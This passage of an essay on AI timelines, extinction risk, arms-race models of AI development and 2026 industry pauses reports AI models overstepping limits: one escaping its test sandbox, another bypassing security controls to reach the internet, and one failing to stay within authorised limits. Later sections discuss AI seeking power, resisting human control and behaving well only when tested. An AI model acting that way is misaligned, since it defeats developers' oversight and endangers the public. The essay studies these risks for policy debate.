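Early forecasts of the singularity were often wrong. In 1965, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In a 1996 essay that he later marked obsolete, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. The novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he gave it a better than even chance by 2100. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms,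 and that faster hardware would not remove it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been more confident. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his prediction that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. Kurzweil scored his own past predictions as 86 per cent accurate, but some independent assessors have scored them much lower.

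Current group forecasts range from a few years to a few decades. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), used a stricter standard, requiring AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert expected this in 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely, and would be somewhat later without that assumption.

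These forecasts are for AI that matches or exceeds human professionals. A singularity also requires further progress to superintelligence, for which Chalmers allowed decades. On the slower forecast, human-level AI arrives in 2050, so superintelligence would arrive in 2080 if it took another 30 years. If the yearly extinction risk is 0.05 per cent, humanity has less than a 3 per cent chance of dying out by then. If superintelligence came as early as 2032, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent.

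The chance that extinction comes before a singularity depends heavily on how likely a very late singularity is, which a forecast with a single date leaves out. Suppose someone gives a singularity a 50 per cent chance of coming in 10 years, 30 per cent in 50 years and 20 per cent in 300 years. At the same annual risk, the chance of extinction coming first is about 3.8 per cent, and almost three-quarters of that comes from the 300-year case. The claim that war will kill us before machines do is therefore most plausible to people who think superintelligence is very far away. They can reasonably say that work on AI is less urgent, but the long wait alone would make it less urgent, even in a peaceful world.

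Recent progress in AI has also made Bostrom less willing to treat the singularity as remote. In Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan*, he says he is impressed by the speed of development and that the world seems to be on track towards AI as intelligent as humans. Asked whether he still thought AI a bigger threat than climate change, he acknowledged that "human civilization might destroy itself in some other way". Both remarks can be true. Ord, for example, puts the existential risk this century at 10 per cent from AI and about 7 per cent from everything else together. On those figures, an existential catastrophe caused by AI is more likely than one that prevents advanced AI from being developed.

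### War and AI can change each other's timing

So far the calculation has treated war and AI as two clocks running side by side. In reality, each can affect the other.

A nuclear war that left survivors could delay AI by destroying power grids, data centres and the few factories that make the most advanced chips. The survivors would also have other priorities for a long time. Including such setbacks gives the fatalist a stronger model than the table. Suppose every catastrophe forces people to restart work on superintelligence from scratch. A project that needs 50 uninterrupted years would then take about 65 years on average, but one that needs 300 would take more than 1,900, because a catastrophe would interrupt nearly every attempt. The extra years leave more time for extinction to happen. If one catastrophe in twenty still kills everyone, extinction comes first 49 per cent of the time for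 the 300-year project and 3 per cent of the time for the 50-year one.

Half is far more worrying than 14 per cent, but the model assumes that survivors save no books, computers or skills, and that building superintelligence takes 300 years of peace. Current forecasts make the second assumption hard to defend. Even if both assumptions held, people working on AI safety would have about an even chance of working on a problem that humanity eventually faces, though their work might not survive the wars.

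War could also speed up AI development. The Second World War led governments to pay for nuclear weapons, radar and some of the first electronic computers much sooner than they otherwise would have. A government fighting for survival today might give AI companies whatever electricity and money they asked for, put their systems into weapons and skip the testing it would have required in peacetime. Superintelligence might then arrive earlier and be controlled by more dangerous people.

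AI's effect on the risk of war is just as hard to predict. If AI could find hidden submarines by analysing sonar and satellite data, a government might believe it could destroy an enemy's missiles before they were launched. The enemy would then have reason to launch early. A state that expected its rival to build superintelligence first might attack the rival's data centres to prevent it. But AI could also help inspectors verify treaties or officers recognise false alarms.

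If the approach of superintelligence makes war more likely, the yearly risk of extinction will rise just before a singularity. Suppose the risk is 0.05 per cent a year for 45 years and 0.5 per cent a year for the next five. The chance of extinction within the 50 years is then 4.6 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent if the yearly risk stays at 0.05 per cent. A larger increase would raise the chance further, and a fatalist could say that the race to build AI will cause our extinction before AI itself does.

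That version of the argument is inconsistent with the claim that AI safety is irrelevant because war comes first. If AI development helps cause the war, governments can reduce the risk of war by changing how they develop AI. For example, they could keep AI systems out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or give rivals a way to check that nobody is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. These measures would be worth taking even if superintelligence never arrived. The fatalist can still answer that competition will stop governments from taking them, but that is the other argument for step 7, in which AI itself is the technology that nobody controls.

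## Can the development of advanced AI be slowed or steered?

The other argument for step 7 is that, even without a war, competition between companies and between governments will stop people from slowing AI down or making it safer.

### The claim that advanced AI is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, hold an unusually strong version of this view. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay its arrival. To a first approximation, they write, "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They think their company can only choose between building machines that replace human workers and waiting for someone else to do so.

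Barnett and colleagues rely partly on simultaneous invention, as earlier determinists did, but they also propose a test for cases of restraint. They argue that governments can easily restrict a technology when something else does the same job at a similar price, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. The test is therefore whether governments can restrict a technology with unique capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop their spread. Other restrictions they list also failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism, and Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but people smuggled the designs out. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as an exception, but point out that cloning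 would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage.

By this test AI should be very hard to restrain. If machines can in principle do any task, a country that refuses them will fall far behind. The argument is serious, but it supports less than the essay's title suggests, because Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". That may be all that people who want to prevent extinction need. If rules delayed a dangerous system from 2030 to 2035, researchers would have five more years to learn how to control it, and a rule about testing could help even without a delay. The Mechanize founders don't treat extinction as inevitable either, and expect automation to bring medical cures and abundance.

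Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that the advertisement shows the people behind it don't really believe their cause is inevitable, since they wouldn't need to work for it if they did. This is unfair, because someone can think a technology is bound to come and still work for it because they want it sooner. But working for that reason makes sense only if people can affect when the technology comes.

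Drago, who co-founded another start-up, makes a better argument, that people can sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive. Tools for attacking computers need not come before tools for defending them. Governments subsidised solar and wind power, and investors backed them, until they could compete with fossil fuels. Even if people can restrain a technology only when it has a good substitute, they can sometimes create that substitute. Drago hopes to do this with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. However, renewable energy took decades to become competitive, and AI developers may automate most work in less time.

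Drago also objects that nobody can test the inevitability claim, because its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. They can avoid this danger by saying beforehand which technologies offer one. His historical example is less convincing. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, which shows that people can ignore a useful invention. But the Spanish conquered them and brought carts, as a determinist who stresses competition would expect.

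A determinist can also care a great deal about what happens next. The blogger keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, gives technological determinism as the reason for worrying about AI. If governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, the citizens won't necessarily have good lives.

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI to build the most capable AI models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", but he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The cadets at West Point told Chalmers much the same about foreign rivals. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this because he runs an AI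 company, so his saying it is weak evidence, but he could still be right about the rivals.

### How a race trades safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this competition mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

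The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is small, the teams have similar capabilities, so a team that drops its precautions can easily overtake the others. The teams also feel some enmity *e* towards one another. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

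Suppose there are five teams, μ is 2, *e* is 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them start with a safety level of 0.9. One team considers lowering its level by 0.01:

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, or 0.005.
2. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, or 0.9, so the cut gains the team about 0.0045.
3. If it wins, which happens one time in five, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so the cut costs it 0.002.

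The gain exceeds the loss, so the team cuts its precautions, and so do the others. They keep cutting until the gain falls to 0.002, which happens when *s* is 0.4. The winner then has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Every team would have been better off if all had kept to full safety, because each would have had a 20 per cent chance of building a successful AI instead of 8 per cent.

With two teams, each wins half the time, so the same cut loses a team 0.005. Starting from full safety, the cut would also gain the team 0.005, so neither team has a reason to make it. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, teams choose *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if this is more than 1.

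Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for races in which the teams know more. The table applies them to several cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
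| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more information raise the risk in this table, and a greater role for skill lowers it. Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and because the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows when all capabilities are public. If *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. These patterns have exceptions. For example, when teams know only their own capabilities, *e* is 0.5 and μ is 4, the risk is slightly lower with five teams (4.0 per cent) than with two (4.7 per cent), because the winner of a larger race is less likely to be a weak team with a reason to gamble.

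Information is dangerous here because it tells teams how close their rivals are, whereas states in the earlier arms-race example needed it to check whether a rival was keeping a promise. Inspectors could therefore reduce the danger by confirming that a company follows safety rules without revealing how capable its models are.

The model shows why developers who fear a disaster may still risk one, but people could change some of the causes without abandoning AI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust, running joint projects, and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage. Teams on better terms might also agree to take more precautions than each would choose alone.

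The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has no laws, courts or second race, and it assumes that a team can buy complete safety if it goes slowly enough. Some precautions may also help a company compete, since customers don't want an AI that leaks their data. Amodei hopes to use this to start what he calls a race to the top. He asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. In the model's terms, Anthropic's example may lead its rivals to take more precautions, but its racing may also give them a reason to cut back.

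### What happened in 2026

Events in early 2026 seemed to support the determinists' view. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the reasoning of a team in the race model that can take precautions only when it is well ahead.

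By the summer, however, researchers and industry leaders were calling for slower development, including in a July letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test models. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies, unlike the drivers, had made no formal agreement.

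In September Amodei said that "we must slow the pace" at which companies make AI more capable. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models the same month, after one bypassed its security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

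On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of its own. It had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

| Company and month | What it held back | For how long |
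|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training that prepares its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind | Two weeks for the first; the second went ahead on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training exercises and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
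| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced when it shelved the model |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

(The August details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.)

The companies made all these decisions voluntarily and could reverse them without anyone else's agreement. Some of the pauses were also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue at Anthropic and will make up some of the lost time, though Amodei may extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he describes his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

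Meanwhile, new models kept appearing. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon a week later. In early November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber with a cybersecurity rating of "critical", according to a headline on the page of Yicai's news item *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* ("Two AI giants call for slower AI development on the same day", 2026).

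AI development did not stop in 2026, and nobody can yet say how much the pauses slowed it. They still count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, because OpenAI said its September pause had done real harm to its competitive position, and both companies expect slowing down to be expensive. The companies may well have paused partly because they could spare a few weeks, or because they gain from looking responsible. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its initial public offering, which raised $81.3 billion. But if companies pause to impress customers or lawmakers, then public pressure can help slow AI down.

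### How much time can a pause gain?

A company that pauses alone can delay the most advanced AI only until a rival catches up. If it leads by three months and pauses for six weeks, the next advance comes six weeks later. If it pauses for six months, the advance comes only about three months later, because a rival makes it instead. Delaying it by the full six months would require the rivals to pause too. Actual delays won't match these figures exactly, since followers often learn from the leader and may slow down when it does. But the example shows why short pauses are easy and long ones need an agreement or a law.

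Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are insufficient, because one careless company could endanger everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and proposes principles for a law covering companies that build the most advanced models. According to Diario TI's summary, regulators could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do. If the evaluators kept what they learned about capabilities confidential, they would provide the information that is useful in the race model without revealing the kind that is dangerous.

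He also wants to limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. The effect depends on how fast progress would otherwise be. If each model takes 120 days to develop, ten models take 1,200 days, and a 14-day wait after each adds 140 days, or 12 per cent. If the first model takes 120 days but each one helps develop its successor in half the time, ten models take only about 240 days, and the same waits extend this to 380. With 90-day waits, it becomes 1,140. Even a short fixed wait would therefore have the most effect on runaway improvement, which is what worries people about a singularity. It would not stop companies from using older models in the meantime, and a company outside the law could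 ignore it.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed another kind of limit. They want to cap how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raise the caps as safety techniques improve. According to Yicai, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its own future. That is easy to say before having to choose, but a determinist would expect a leading competitor to say the opposite.

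Governments have done less. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, September 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). A few days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that Congress can take several years to act, by which time AI may have changed beyond recognition.

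In September the United States and China also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a wider dialogue. Talks alone don't limit what either country builds, but they could make a misunderstanding less likely, as the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis did without limiting weapons. By the end of November, calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington, where Lotz expected the balance of power to shift soon. The claim that no law will ever slow AI is therefore a prediction about politics, which may come true but doesn't follow from the race model.

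### Four ways to survive powerful AI

Even if nobody can stop AI, people might survive it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could do so:

- **Technical barriers:** scientists never find out how to make AI extremely powerful.
- **A ban:** humanity forbids the research that would make it so.
- **Benign goals:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but destroying humanity would not serve its goals.
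- **Reliable detection:** some AI systems would destroy humanity, but people can always find them and switch them off.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. (Cappelen and colleagues count a drastic, lasting fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction, so they mean something closer to existential risk than to extinction.) The inevitability claim, if true, rules out technical barriers and a ban, but not the other two.

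Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk for several imaginary people with different opinions. Each percentage in the table applies only if the routes to its left have failed. The last column shows the risk if technical barriers and a ban are impossible.

| | Technical barriers | Ban | Benign goals | Reliable detection | Risk | Risk without the first two routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
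| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Believer in benign goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |

Losing two routes worsens everyone's outlook, especially that of people who had put their hopes in a ban. But even the pessimist gives humanity a 19 per cent chance. Work on the remaining routes would be futile only if it could not make them any more likely to succeed. The opinions in the table are invented, so we cannot use them to estimate the risk.

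#### Is a ban really impossible?

The inevitability claim may not even rule out the second route. Cappelen and colleagues see serious obstacles to a ban, because people disagree about the danger, governments and companies want the benefits, and each would have to trust the others to stop. But Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could change this. In 2024 Amodei told an interviewer that "we don't have an emergency", and that industries yield to the state only in an emergency.

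Events in 2026 partly support them, since OpenAI paused twice after its models broke out of their limits. But Cappelen and colleagues also predict that people will treat accidents as faults to correct, and OpenAI did this when it looked for better safeguards while still aiming to build superintelligence. A larger accident would be more likely to lead to a ban, but it is less likely to happen and might kill a great many people first.

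This leads them to suggest that if a safety technique prevents an AI from destroying a city in 2030, governments may see no need for a ban, and a stronger AI may destroy humanity in 2040. They recommend preparing to use accidents and near-accidents to win support for restrictions, but they don't conclude that people should let disasters happen. Publicly reporting near-accidents seems a much better way to win support than allowing more accidents.

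Enforcement may also be easier than the encryption case suggests. People could copy encryption software for almost nothing, but training a leading AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips that few factories can make. Cappelen and colleagues mention proposals to monitor these chips and restrict what buyers do with them. However, a thief can copy a trained model, and researchers may learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Monitoring might therefore work for some years without supporting a permanent ban. Cappelen and colleagues count that as a failure because they consider the next few thousand years, but it could be very useful to people who need time to make AI safer.

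#### Can people make powerful AI safe?

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI will have benign goals. Companies will train it to serve their own interests against those of other people, it will compete with humans for resources, and it may resist human control. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so an AI might seek power whatever its ultimate goal is.

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc replies that conflict need not lead to destruction. Countries favour their own citizens and often fight one another, but nobody infers from this alone that they will destroy humanity. A parent needs some money and influence to look after a child, but doesn't seek unlimited amounts of either. To show that AI would destroy humanity, one would have to show that this was the best way to achieve its goals as a whole, including any wish to avoid violence or defer to people.

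Svarc also criticises the evidence that current training methods fail. Many of the examples come from older systems trained in other ways, and in one study the researchers deliberately designed many of the failures. These are good criticisms of an argument for doom, but they don't show that AI will be benign. Svarc doesn't claim that it will, and says that any account of what goals future AI will have is speculative.

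The objection to reliable detection resembles step 3. Every safeguard has a weak point, such as a tired supervisor or a faulty off switch, and small risks add up. As with war, disaster is not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough, and AI could help researchers lower it by finding weaknesses in other AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that progress will be uneven, so new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to contain them. They are probably right, but whether one such period would be fatal depends on how dangerous the new abilities are and how quickly people react. A speed limit could influence this.

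### Does competition undermine safety work too?

Instead of pointing to the trend, the pessimist can make the stronger reply that even if competition cannot close the last two routes directly, it can deprive them of the effort they need. In the race model, the teams always want a safe AI but cut their precautions to win. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expect companies and governments to compete if AI is valuable, and warn that rapid progress may leave too little attention for safety. Cappelen and colleagues add that success does not last, because whenever developers have a safe system, they use the opportunity to build a more powerful one, which may not be safe.

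This reply is correct but incomplete. Suppose the moderate optimist gives benign goals and reliable detection a 50 per cent chance each, which leaves a 25 per cent risk once the other routes are closed. If competition halves both chances, the risk rises to 56 per cent. If it cuts them to 5 per cent, the risk is 90 per cent. But the more competition raises the risk, the more reducing competition would lower it. An agreement that restored the two chances from 25 to 50 per cent would lower the risk by 31 percentage points, even if it did not delay AI at all. The pessimist must therefore also show that nobody can reduce the competition or its effects before concluding that prevention is futile.

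Competition did not prevent all safety and security work in 2026. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, began moving more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. These figures measure effort, and nobody knows how much this work lowers the risk of extinction. The number of problems could equally be a sign that the company had let its models get far ahead of its security.

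A catastrophe would be bad for business, so AI companies have a reason to prevent one. Bales and colleagues think relying on this self-interest is reasonable in principle but may fail in practice, because developers can't fix a fault they don't foresee, and an AI might behave well in tests and dangerously afterwards. Companies therefore have the strongest commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice early. They have less reason to spend time on faults that might appear only in a much more powerful system, because by then the company that looked for them may already have lost to its competitors. Outside evaluators and legal requirements would help most with these later faults, provided they apply to every competitor.
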